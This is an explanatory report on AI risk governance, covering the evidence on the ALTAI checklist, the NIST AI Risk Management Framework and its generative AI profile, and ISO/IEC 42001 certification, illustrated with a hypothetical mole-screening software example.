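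The evidence for this reply is still thin. Borg and colleagues did not compare their team with one that worked without ALTAI, and the SMIRK developers might have found the same problems anyway, because they had already held a workshop on hazards and were following an automotive safety standard. Rajamäki and colleagues report useful discussions and many recommendations, but not whether the projects made changes or became safer as a result. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for AI ethics assurance, reports that ALTAI itself offers too few recommendations that industry developers can act on.

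These lists are worth using inside a project, where an honest "no" is more useful than a high score. But their results are poor evidence for a buyer unless the supplier also provides supporting material. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* matches ALTAI's requirements to documents that could support them, such as reports of attack tests for robustness and records of data and model versions for transparency. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems could ask both suppliers for these documents and ignore the scores.

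## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: voluntary guidance

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is one detailed guide to the records a careful AI supplier would have. A hospital could use it when asking two suppliers for test reports and data records. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies, so organisations can adopt all, some or none of the framework. Those that adopt it do not receive a certificate.

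Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's introduction to the project, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Version 1.0 came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Its definition of an AI system follows the OECD's original 2019 wording.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The consequences can be good as well as bad, because an organisation has to weigh both when deciding whether to use a system.

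### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

| Characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so under the expected conditions |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attack and unauthorised access, and copes with unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get the information about it that suits their role, and someone answers for the results |
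| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it works and what its outputs mean |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users have dealt with discrimination and other harmful bias |

NIST gives these characteristics different roles. Validity and reliability are the base, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy, however well it protects privacy. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others, because outsiders can hardly tell whether an opaque system is safe or fair. NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which rules out averaging the seven into one score.

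The characteristics can conflict, as the OECD's principles can, and NIST does not say which should take priority either. But it expects organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and to justify their choices.

On fairness, NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without any intent to discriminate. Suppose clinics want software that uses photographs of moles to identify patients who need an urgent dermatology appointment. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. If poorer districts have few dermatologists, the medical records used to train the software will include few patients from those districts. Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative data or errors in the calculations, such as a training set with very few photographs of dark skin. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people use the output, such as when a nurse ignores a worrying mole because the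 software classified it as harmless.

Removing these biases would not guarantee fairness. The mole software could be equally accurate for everyone but available only to patients with a recent smartphone. NIST gives similar examples, including systems that are balanced across demographic groups but inaccessible to people with disabilities.

### Four functions and 72 subcategories

The second half of the framework, called the Core, describes the work an organisation can do to give its AI systems the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST divides this work into four functions, which contain 19 categories and, within those, 72 subcategories.

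| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and plans for problems with suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Describes the system, its purpose and setting, and whom it could help or harm |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Chooses metrics, tests the system and tracks risks over time |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decides whether to go ahead, deals with the most important risks and responds to incidents |

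Govern applies to the whole organisation, and the other three functions mostly apply to particular systems. An organisation with ten AI systems could write one set of Govern policies but would need to map, measure and manage each system separately. NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern and then Map, though they may work in any order and should return to earlier steps as they learn more.

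Each subcategory describes a result rather than a method. Govern 1.6, for example, calls for a way to keep an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. A small firm could satisfy it with a spreadsheet, while a large bank would probably need dedicated software and someone to follow up with departments that don't report.

NIST's online companion to the framework, the Playbook, suggests actions and documents for the subcategories. Some of its material resembles the ALTAI questionnaire. For example, the part on Measure includes the question "What testing, if any, has the entity conducted" to find the system's errors and limitations. An organisation can truthfully answer "none", but it then has a written record that it did not test.

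In its guide *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, interprets the Measure function as a call for regular testing of validity, safety, security, fairness and other characteristics, with attention to civil liberties. This fairly summarises the subjects that Measure covers. Each organisation still decides how often to test and how good the results have to be.

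### One risk from Govern to Manage

The clinics' main worry might be that the software misses more cancers in patients with dark skin. Under Govern, the clinics would prepare for such risks before choosing a product. They would name the people who can approve or stop an AI system (Govern 2.1), make senior managers responsible for the decision (Govern 2.3) and set rules for how much checking a system needs (Govern 1.3). Because they are buying the software, they would also plan what to do if the supplier's system fails (Govern 6.2).

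Under Map, the clinics would describe how they intend to use the software, including that nurses will photograph moles with ordinary phones in unevenly lit rooms and that patients will range from teenagers to people in their nineties (Map 1.1). They would find out what the software was not built to recognise (Map 2.2), and might learn that most of the training photographs showed light skin. They would then estimate how likely a missed cancer is and how much harm it would do (Map 5.1). They would also record how much risk they would accept (Map 1.5).

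Under Measure, they would test the software in conditions like their own (Measure 2.3), using nurses' phone photographs instead of pictures from a specialist camera. Under Measure 2.11, which covers the worry about skin colour, they would ensure that "fairness and bias", as identified under Map, "are evaluated and results are documented". NIST does not specify a metric, a minimum number of patients or a maximum difference between groups.

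Suppose the clinics collect photographs of 500 cancers in light-skinned patients, and the software misses 30 of them, or 6%. They can find only 20 cancers in dark-skinned patients, of which the software misses three, or 15%. The second rate is two and a half times the first, but with so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 3% to 38%. The software could therefore be slightly better for dark-skinned patients or much worse. NIST recommends reporting such uncertainty alongside the results. The clinics would satisfy the wording of Measure 2.11 by recording both rates, but they still would not know whether the product is safe for everyone.

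Under Manage, they would decide what to do. NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk:

- **Mitigate it.** A doctor could look at every photograph from a patient with dark skin until the clinics have more data.
- **Transfer it.** The supplier could agree to pay compensation for missed cancers, although this would not help the patient medically.
- **Avoid it.** The clinics could decide not to use the software.
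- **Accept it.** The clinics could use the software as it is and record their reasons.

They should also compare the software with alternatives that do not use AI (Manage 2.1), such as training nurses to recognise suspicious moles. If they go ahead, they need a way to switch the software off (Manage 2.4), a plan for monitoring it (Manage 4.1) and a procedure for telling affected people about errors (Manage 4.3).

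### Measurement without a threshold

Two groups of clinics could get identical test results and make opposite decisions, and both could say they had followed the framework. The framework comes closest to a pass mark in Measure 2.6, under which the remaining safety risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. But the organisation chooses that tolerance unless a law, regulator or professional body has already set it.

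NIST has good reasons for not setting limits. The framework, like the OECD principles, covers too many uses for one error rate to suit them all. NIST also says experts disagree on how to measure many AI risks, and warns that people can game a metric or use it for purposes it wasn't designed to serve. For example, a national limit on differences between groups might encourage suppliers to choose test photographs on which their products barely pass.

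The more serious objection is that the organisation sets the limit on risk. NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, but a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed bears most of that risk. The framework provides for consulting affected communities, but Measure 1.3 makes this depend on the organisation's own risk tolerance, so an organisation that is comfortable with risk has less reason to consult the people exposed to it.

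NIST does set one limit, which is that organisations should stop developing and using a system when severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risk. This would apply to the mole software if the clinics discovered that it was missing half of all cancers. It is less helpful in the much more common case where a system is useful to most people and somewhat worse for a minority.

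A supplier's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" is hard to interpret. NIST says that the actions in the Core are not a checklist, and it allows organisations with limited resources to select only some of the categories. One supplier could mean that it has worked through all 72 subcategories for the product on sale, while another could mean only that its lawyers have written an AI policy. No outside body has to check either statement. Measure 1.3 recommends involving people who were not front-line developers of the system in assessments, but they can be the supplier's own employees.

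A buyer can get more out of the framework by asking for the records it recommends. Four are especially useful:

- the test data and metrics the supplier used (Measure 2.1);
- the conditions in which the system may not work well (Measure 2.5);
- the risks that remain after the supplier has done what it can, which NIST wants suppliers to document for buyers and users (Manage 1.4);
- the risks and characteristics that the supplier has not measured or cannot measure (Measure 1.1).

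The last item is probably the most revealing. A supplier that has tested its product seriously will know of something it could not measure, such as performance on rare cancers. If a supplier says it has measured everything, either the product is unusually simple or the supplier does not understand it well.

### Profiles and the special case of generative AI

NIST expects organisations and sectors to adapt the framework by writing profiles, which apply its functions and subcategories to a particular use, technology or industry. It gives hiring and fair housing as examples. The US State Department wrote a profile on AI and human rights (NIST programme page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025).

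An organisation can also plan improvements by comparing a current profile, which records what it does now, with a target profile, which records what it wants to do. If the clinics now test software only before buying it but want to test it again after each update, the comparison shows that they need someone to track updates and a stock of photographs that the supplier has not seen.

The best-known profile is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024. It covers systems that produce text, images, sound or other content, and it identifies 12 areas of risk that such systems create or make worse. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists them:

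| Risk area | Example of the concern |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | A model helps someone make a weapon |
| Confabulation | A model states something false with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | A chatbot encourages self-harm |
| Data privacy | A model reveals personal details from its training data |
| Environmental impacts | Training and running models uses a great deal of energy |
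| Harmful bias | An image generator shows nearly all surgeons as white men |
| Human-AI configuration | People trust a chatbot too much or become attached to it |
| Information integrity | Someone produces convincing false news in large quantities |
| Information security | A model helps attackers, or attackers manipulate the model |
| Intellectual property | A model reproduces a copyrighted text |
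| Obscene or degrading content | Someone makes sexual images of a real person without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | A product contains a model or data whose origin its maker cannot trace |

The profile proposes more than 200 actions and links them to the four functions, as Dhiman notes. This makes it more concrete than the main framework, but it leaves organizations the same freedom. A law firm worried about confabulation could check the case citations in a sample of a chatbot's answers and record how many were invented. The firm would still have to decide how large the sample should be and whether to accept one false citation in a thousand only if a lawyer will read every document.

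The table also mixes very different kinds of risk. A company that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings has good reason to test for confabulation and privacy leaks, but it can do almost nothing about the risk that the underlying model would help someone make a weapon. Only the model's developer can test for that in depth or change the training. A buyer reading a supplier's account of the 12 areas should therefore check which ones the supplier tested itself and which it left to the model's developer.

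NIST is preparing more profiles, including one on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, for which it released a concept note in April 2026, according to the current version of its programme page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The draft "Cyber AI Profile" it published in December 2025 belongs to its separate Cybersecurity Framework. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. A supplier that follows this profile may have a secure product, but following it is little evidence that the product is accurate or fair.

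### The 2.0 draft and the dispute over wording

NIST had promised a formal review of the framework by 2028, but the White House asked for changes sooner. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as NIST's *Executive Summary* page for version 1.0 records. The White House presented this as part of protecting free speech.

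On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor to version 1.0. It is titled "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework" (SI RMF 2.0) because the administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence". The new title does not limit the framework to systems that surpass humans.

*AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), an article for an industrial-security news site, reports that the draft keeps the four functions and has 72 subcategories. The draft covers generative AI and agents more fully and explains more clearly who in an organisation does what. It also links the functions more closely to the stages of a system's life and puts more emphasis on using risk management to gain the benefits of AI. Organisations that already use version 1.0 should not need to change much. NIST is accepting comments until 8 February 2027, so the final text may differ.

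The attention to agents fills a gap. An agent that reads a patient's mole photograph, books an appointment and writes to the patient's insurer can do harm in more ways than software that only sorts photographs. Version 1.0 has general provisions for human oversight (Map 3.5) and for switching systems off (Manage 2.4), but an organisation has to work out how to apply them when an agent takes dozens of actions before anyone checks its work.

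Of the three subjects that the White House wanted removed, DEI is the most prominent in version 1.0. The heading of Govern 3 gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's setting. None of the 72 subcategories mentions climate change or misinformation. Measure 2.12 does cover the environmental impact of training and managing models, and misinformation is covered mainly in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity.

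The White House's list did not include fairness or harmful bias, so NIST could follow the instruction and still keep fairness as one of its characteristics. NIST could reword subcategories without removing any, so the total could stay at 72 even if the content changed. Readers comparing the two versions can start with the seventh characteristic, Govern 3, Map 1.2, Measure 2.11 and Measure 2.12.

Changes to the passages on diversity could also indirectly weaken the measurement of bias. Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias "as identified in the MAP function", so a team tests for the problems it has already thought of. NIST argues in version 1.0 that diverse teams make more assumptions explicit and notice more risks. If nobody on the clinics' team thinks about skin colour at the Map stage, nobody may test for it later, even if Measure 2.11 is unchanged.

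A supporter of the removal could reply that the clinics need a dermatologist, of any background, who knows how melanoma looks on dark skin. Version 1.0 also calls for domain experts and feedback from outside the team, which could catch the same problem without any reference to demographic diversity. This reply is convincing for risks that specialists already know about, but weaker for new products, where the people affected by a problem are often the first to notice it.

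### How voluntary guidance gains legal weight

The federal government first promoted the framework by executive order. President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI was one reason NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile. The order's revocation in January 2025 did not affect the framework's standing, Dhiman explains, because NIST had issued the framework as voluntary guidance.

The framework has a more direct effect in procurement, where US agencies increasingly treat it as a baseline. An agency buying the mole software could require the supplier to hand over its test data and metrics (Measure 2.1) before payment. But if the agency wanted a minimum level of performance, it would have to write the number into the contract. A clause that only required the supplier to "comply with the NIST AI RMF" would give the agency little to enforce, since the framework lets users choose among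 its categories.

Some states have gone further and made the framework part of a legal defence. Colorado's AI act of 2024, which the state has since replaced, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A company accused of breaking it could defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected the violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. This was an affirmative defence, so the company had to prove these facts. A company that adopted the framework mainly for that protection needs to review the new law.

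Texas included a similar provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026. As enacted, the law protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the profile rather than the main framework, a company that has worked only with the main framework's 72 subcategories may not qualify. NIST can also change what a company needs to do to qualify by updating the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

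Supporters of such defences argue that they give companies a reason to look for problems. Without a defence, a company that tests for discrimination creates evidence that opponents could use in court, while a company that does not test can say it did not know. A defence for companies that test and fix what they find removes some of that disadvantage.

The drawback is that NIST did not write the framework as a legal standard. If the clinics recorded a large difference between miss rates, chose to accept it and were later accused of discrimination, they could argue that they had fully followed Measure 2.11 and chosen one of NIST's four permitted responses. Their opponents could argue that no reasonable organisation would have tolerated the difference. A judge could not use the framework to decide who was right, because it lets the organisation being sued decide how large a difference to accept.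 The Colorado and Texas provisions partly avoid this problem by protecting only companies that discover violations themselves, and Colorado's also required the company to correct them.

Voluntary guidance can matter even where no law mentions it. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, discusses the separate Cyber AI Profile and observes that following NIST's voluntary documents affects how customers, investors and regulators see a company. Goodwin sells help with compliance, so it has an interest in making these documents seem important. Its observation is still plausible, because after an accident, a company that had ignored the best-known guidance in its field would have to explain why.

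### Adoption and its effects

Dhiman describes the framework as widely adopted, but adoption is hard to define because organisations may use only part of it. A survey that asked companies whether they "use the NIST AI RMF" would count as users both a bank that tests every system against all 72 subcategories and a start-up that only lists the seven characteristics on its website. A more useful survey would ask which subcategories a company applies, to how many of its systems, and whether it has ever delayed or cancelled a system as a result.

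It is even harder to tell whether the framework makes AI systems safer. When NIST published version 1.0, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems". It expected users to benefit mostly from better processes, such as clearer documentation, more explicit decisions about whether to deploy a system, and a stronger culture of risk management. An organisation could make all these improvements and still buy software for assessing moles that misses too many cancers.

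A simple comparison between companies that use the framework and companies that do not could easily overstate its benefits, because careful companies are more likely to adopt it and might have safer systems anyway. Counting reported incidents could understate the benefits. Govern 4.3 and Manage 4.3 encourage organisations to identify and communicate incidents, so a company might report more failures after adopting the framework only because it had started to look for them.

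A better study would measure the systems themselves. Researchers could take a large group of clinics, help a randomly chosen half apply the framework, and then have dermatologists check the same number of photographs from every clinic for missed cancers. The researchers would also need to record how each clinic used the software, because two clinics with the same product may differ mainly in whether a nurse feels free to overrule it.

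## ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation

The supplier of the mole software could offer the clinics a certificate from an outside auditor, which NIST does not provide. In December 2023 ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001, which Dhiman describes as the first international standard to specify requirements for an AI management system. Auditors check how an organisation runs its AI work, and the certificate belongs to the organisation rather than to any of its products.

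Any organisation that provides or uses AI products, including a sole trader, can apply the standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged in 2024 as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. European standards bodies approved an identical version of the ISO (2023) text in March 2026, but becoming a European standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Seven clauses of requirements

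The first three clauses cover the standard's purpose, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security. A company that follows either of those standards can reuse many of its existing procedures.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the mole-software company might show an auditor |
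|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, who has an interest in its AI systems, and where the management system begins and ends | A scope document that includes the mole software but leaves out a chatbot for billing questions |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities | The policy, and the name of the manager who can stop a release |
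| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess effects on people, and set objectives | A list of risks that includes missed melanomas, with a plan for reducing them |
| 7. Support | Provide skilled people, awareness, communication and controlled documents | Training records for the staff who label photographs |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, control outside suppliers, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes | A risk assessment from before the latest model update |
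| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | An internal audit report and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving the system | A record that traces wrong labels to a contractor's unclear instructions |

The clauses work as a cycle. Suppose the company's monitoring shows that the software misses more melanomas after a phone maker changes how its cameras process colour. If that breaches one of the company's requirements, clause 10 obliges it to correct the problem and deal with the consequences, which could include warning clinics about recent results. It must also look for the cause, check whether other phones have the same problem, and review whether the correction worked. A company without such a system might retrain the model and forget about the patients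 the model had already misclassified.

Most of the requirements leave the content to the organisation. The AI policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system, but clause 5 doesn't list any ethical principles the policy must contain. Objectives must be measurable only "if practicable". The organisation must carry out internal audits at planned intervals, but it chooses the intervals. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and may decide that it isn't.

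### Risks to the company and effects on people

Clause 6 requires both a risk assessment and an AI system impact assessment. In the risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could help or hinder its own AI objectives. It then estimates the possible consequences for itself, individuals and society, along with their likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk.

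The impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect. It covers deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and its results feed into the risk assessment. For the mole-software company, losing a large customer after bad publicity would be a risk to its objectives. An impact assessment would cover the harm to a patient who is told that a melanoma is harmless and loses six months of treatment. It should also cover foreseeable misuse, such as people photographing their own moles at home and then deciding not to see a doctor.

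Under ISO/IEC 42001, as under the NIST framework, the organisation sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and its own managers approve the risk that remains. ISO/IEC 42001 adds some discipline by requiring the organisation to design its risk assessments so that repeated ones can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". If one team rated a risk as trivial and another rated the same risk as severe, an auditor could reasonably object.

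The organisation must document its impact assessments but does not have to publish them. It decides which interested parties may see the results and when sharing them is appropriate.

ISO/IEC 42005, a 39-page guide published in May 2025 (IEC, 2025), gives more help with writing an impact assessment. It covers when to assess a system during its life and how to record the results. ISO's final draft has sections on the people concerned, actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts, and measures to address harms and benefits. Its annexes include a classification of harms and benefits and advice on using the guide with ISO/IEC 42001. The mole-software company could use it to compare the harm of missed cancers with the benefit of quicker appointments for people who live far from a dermatologist.

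ISO/IEC 42005 contains guidance rather than requirements, so a company can get its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following it. But the auditors must know the guide, so the guide could influence what they accept as a serious assessment.

### The controls and the Statement of Applicability

A control is a measure that keeps a risk at its present level or changes it. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine areas:

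| Area | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data and tools that a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
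| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report harm |
| Use of AI | 3 | Use systems only as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree who is responsible for what |

An organisation does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. It first determines which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks them against Annex A for any it has overlooked, and adds its own where the list is not enough. It lists the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

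An organisation may exclude a control if, for example, its risk assessment found the control unnecessary. A clinic that only uses the mole software could reasonably exclude controls on preparing training data. The company that makes the software would find that exclusion hard to justify, and would find it even harder to justify giving patients and doctors no way to report harm.

Two certified companies can therefore apply different controls, and a buyer can see the difference in their Statements of Applicability. SAP, the German business-software company, has a public web page for its statement. Buyers may have to ask other companies for theirs, because the standard requires organisations to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

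Even an included control can leave the organisation to decide what level of performance is acceptable. Control A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to define and document verification and validation measures for an AI system, and to specify criteria for using them. The guidance in Annex B suggests basing the evaluation plan on factors such as "acceptable error rates" and checking whether the test data represent the intended use, but it does not give an error rate. The organisation may also adapt the guidance or replace it with its own approach, and it need not justify doing so in the Statement of Applicability.

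### From application to certificate

The general rules for an audit come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. A first certification has five main steps:

1. **Scope.** The company and the certification body settle which activities, sites and AI systems the certificate will cover.
2. **Stage 1 audit.** Auditors review the documents and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. They look, for example, at whether it has planned its internal audits and management reviews.
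3. **Stage 2 audit.** Auditors interview staff, examine records and watch people work to see whether the company does what its documents describe.
4. **Nonconformities.** The auditors record any requirement that the company has not met, and the company responds.
5. **Decision.** The certification body decides whether to issue the certificate, using people who did not carry out the audit.

Suppose the mole-software company updated its model 12 times last year, and its procedures require a risk assessment before every update. In stage 2, an auditor might pick three updates and ask to see their assessments. If one were missing because an employee was ill, the auditor would probably record a minor nonconformity. If nobody had ever done one, the auditor would probably record a major nonconformity, because that would cast doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose.

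The certification body can issue a certificate once it has accepted the company's plan for dealing with a minor nonconformity. For a major one, it must first verify that the company has corrected the problem and addressed its cause.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is usually shorter and covers only part of the management system. The company needs a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A company that updates its model every month could release about a dozen versions between two visits. If the company stops meeting the requirements, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. The company then loses the right to advertise the certificate and may lose any contract that depends on it.

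### Rules for the certifiers

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, because an auditor who knows factories well may not know what to ask a machine-learning team. Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of experience related to AI. They also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and some experience of auditing other management systems.

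One year is a low minimum for someone who may have to judge a testing plan for a new kind of model. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to have the skills to cover the technologies and industries within the scope. For the mole software, the team would need to understand image recognition and health care. A team leader must normally have taken part in audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but at least three information-security audits can count instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication.

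ISO also bars certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out clients' internal audits under another name. Certifiers may teach a public course if they provide only generic, publicly available information. They may not outsource their certification work, and they must have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to the client's turnover, to cover damage that results from failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001.

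Another problem is that auditors may not see all the evidence. Before the audit, the client must report whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it cannot, the audit has to wait. Certification therefore doesn't guarantee that the auditors read the source code, and a buyer who cares about this should ask the supplier what they saw.

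Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow these rules. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, combines the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006 with those of ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier that has internally audited a management system to wait two years before certifying it. In March 2026 the certifier BSI (2026) announced that a US body had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to its British and Dutch accreditations. These checks make it less likely that a certificate comes from a friendly or incompetent auditor, although the client still pays the certifier.

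### How much depends on the scope

If the certified unit is part of a larger company, "organisation" in ISO/IEC 42001 refers only to the part within the scope of the management system, and "top management" means the people who run that part. A multinational could therefore have a certified division in one country, with the division's head as its top management, while its other divisions build AI systems without having to follow the standard.

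The certificate held by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows how specific a scope can be. When AWS announced it in November 2024, the company named four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer using Textract to read invoices could infer that an outside auditor had examined how AWS managed that service. The announcement gave no basis for inferring the same about Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service.

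Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers. A certificate for the way AWS runs Bedrock does not cover how each developer trained its model. It also does not cover a start-up that uses one of those models to build a chatbot for tenants. The start-up could truthfully advertise that it runs on certified infrastructure even if it had no procedure for handling tenants' complaints.

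In November 2025, AWS completed its first surveillance audit with no findings, which suggests that the auditors saw no unmet requirement in what they examined. An auditor can reach the same result without testing Amazon Transcribe on a Glaswegian accent, so the audit does not show that the service makes few mistakes with one.

The AI laboratory Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025. Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, issued it. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for dealing with risks from its AI systems. It listed rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. The certificate supports the claim that Anthropic has processes for such testing, but it is not an auditor's finding that its AI model, Claude,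 behaves as intended.

Neither the announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, gives the wording of the scope. An Anthropic support article lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and sends users of consumer products to a different page. This gives a business customer some reason to think that the certificate is relevant to its purchase. The customer needs the certificate, available through Anthropic's online trust centre, to learn whether the scope includes training new models or only running the commercial services.

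Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* names three products in its title: the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. A hurried buyer could mistake it for a certificate that the three products are safe. To prevent this, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certificates to state that they do not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certificates must also identify the version of the Statement of Applicability they are based on, so a buyer can check that the supplier has sent the right one.

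Organisations that mainly use AI rather than develop it can get the same certificate. KPMG Canada (2026), a professional services firm, says its certification gave it practical experience that it can share with clients. A firm that uses AI to help its accountants and a laboratory that trains new models can be certified to the same standard, although their opportunities to do harm are very different.

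Buyers can confirm some certificates online. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, for example, lets them search by company name, certificate number or standard. They should then compare the certificate's scope with the product they want to buy, including the version and the country from which the supplier provides it.

### No official count yet

Certificate numbers usually come from the ISO Survey, which IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) describes as an annual count of certificates from accredited certification bodies. In October 2025, the database IAF CertSearch (2025) held survey results up to 2024. GlobalSTD's summary of the 2024 results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. Numbers in certifiers' advertising are therefore hard to check against an official total.

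Certificates for the older standards are far more common than those for an AI standard could be after one year. GlobalSTD gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 in 2024, 676,232 for the environmental standard ISO 14001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. The ISO 9001 count was only 837,978 in 2023, and the 76% rise probably has more to do with which certifiers reported than with new certificates.

### Orderly processes and bad products

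The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can manage a bad product in an orderly way. Suppose supplier A allows its mole-checking software to miss up to 15% of melanomas, finds in testing that it misses 11%, and releases it. Supplier B sets a limit of 5% for every skin tone. Its software misses 4% of melanomas overall but 8% in patients with dark skin, so supplier B postpones the release.

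Both suppliers have followed their procedures, and both could be certified. If supplier B gave in to commercial pressure and released its software anyway, an auditor could record a nonconformity because the company had broken its own rule. Supplier A could release a product that is worse on average without incurring that nonconformity. An auditor could ask how supplier A chose 15% and whether its impact assessment supports that figure, but the standard sets no number that the auditor could use to overrule it.

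The objection is right about what the certificate directly shows, but a buyer also needs to know what will happen after the sale, which a test report does little to show. If a nurse notices that the software has missed several cancers, someone at the supplier has to receive the report, investigate it and warn other clinics. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for reporting harm and communicating incidents, and auditors can check whether they work. The management system also affects how the supplier handles the next version of the software, which a test report on the current version doesn't cover.

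Product behaviour can also enter the audit indirectly. ISO requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant parts of the management system. If the mole software had missed a cluster of cancers, and someone had noticed, a good auditor would ask whether the cause lay in the training data, the release criteria or the handling of complaints. A product certifier can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence.

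The certificate is therefore a reason to prefer a certified supplier when two products did equally well in relevant tests, but a poor reason to reject an uncertified supplier whose product missed far fewer cancers on the clinics' own photographs.

### What older standards achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies of its effects, but researchers have studied older management-system standards for decades. The evidence suggests that certification can improve results, though by different amounts in different organisations.

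In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the surviving adopters' sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more than those of the comparison group. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

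Higher sales are weak evidence of better products, because a certificate can bring in customers by letting a company bid for contracts that require one. Matching also cannot remove every difference between the groups, because a company that expects to grow may be more likely to seek certification.

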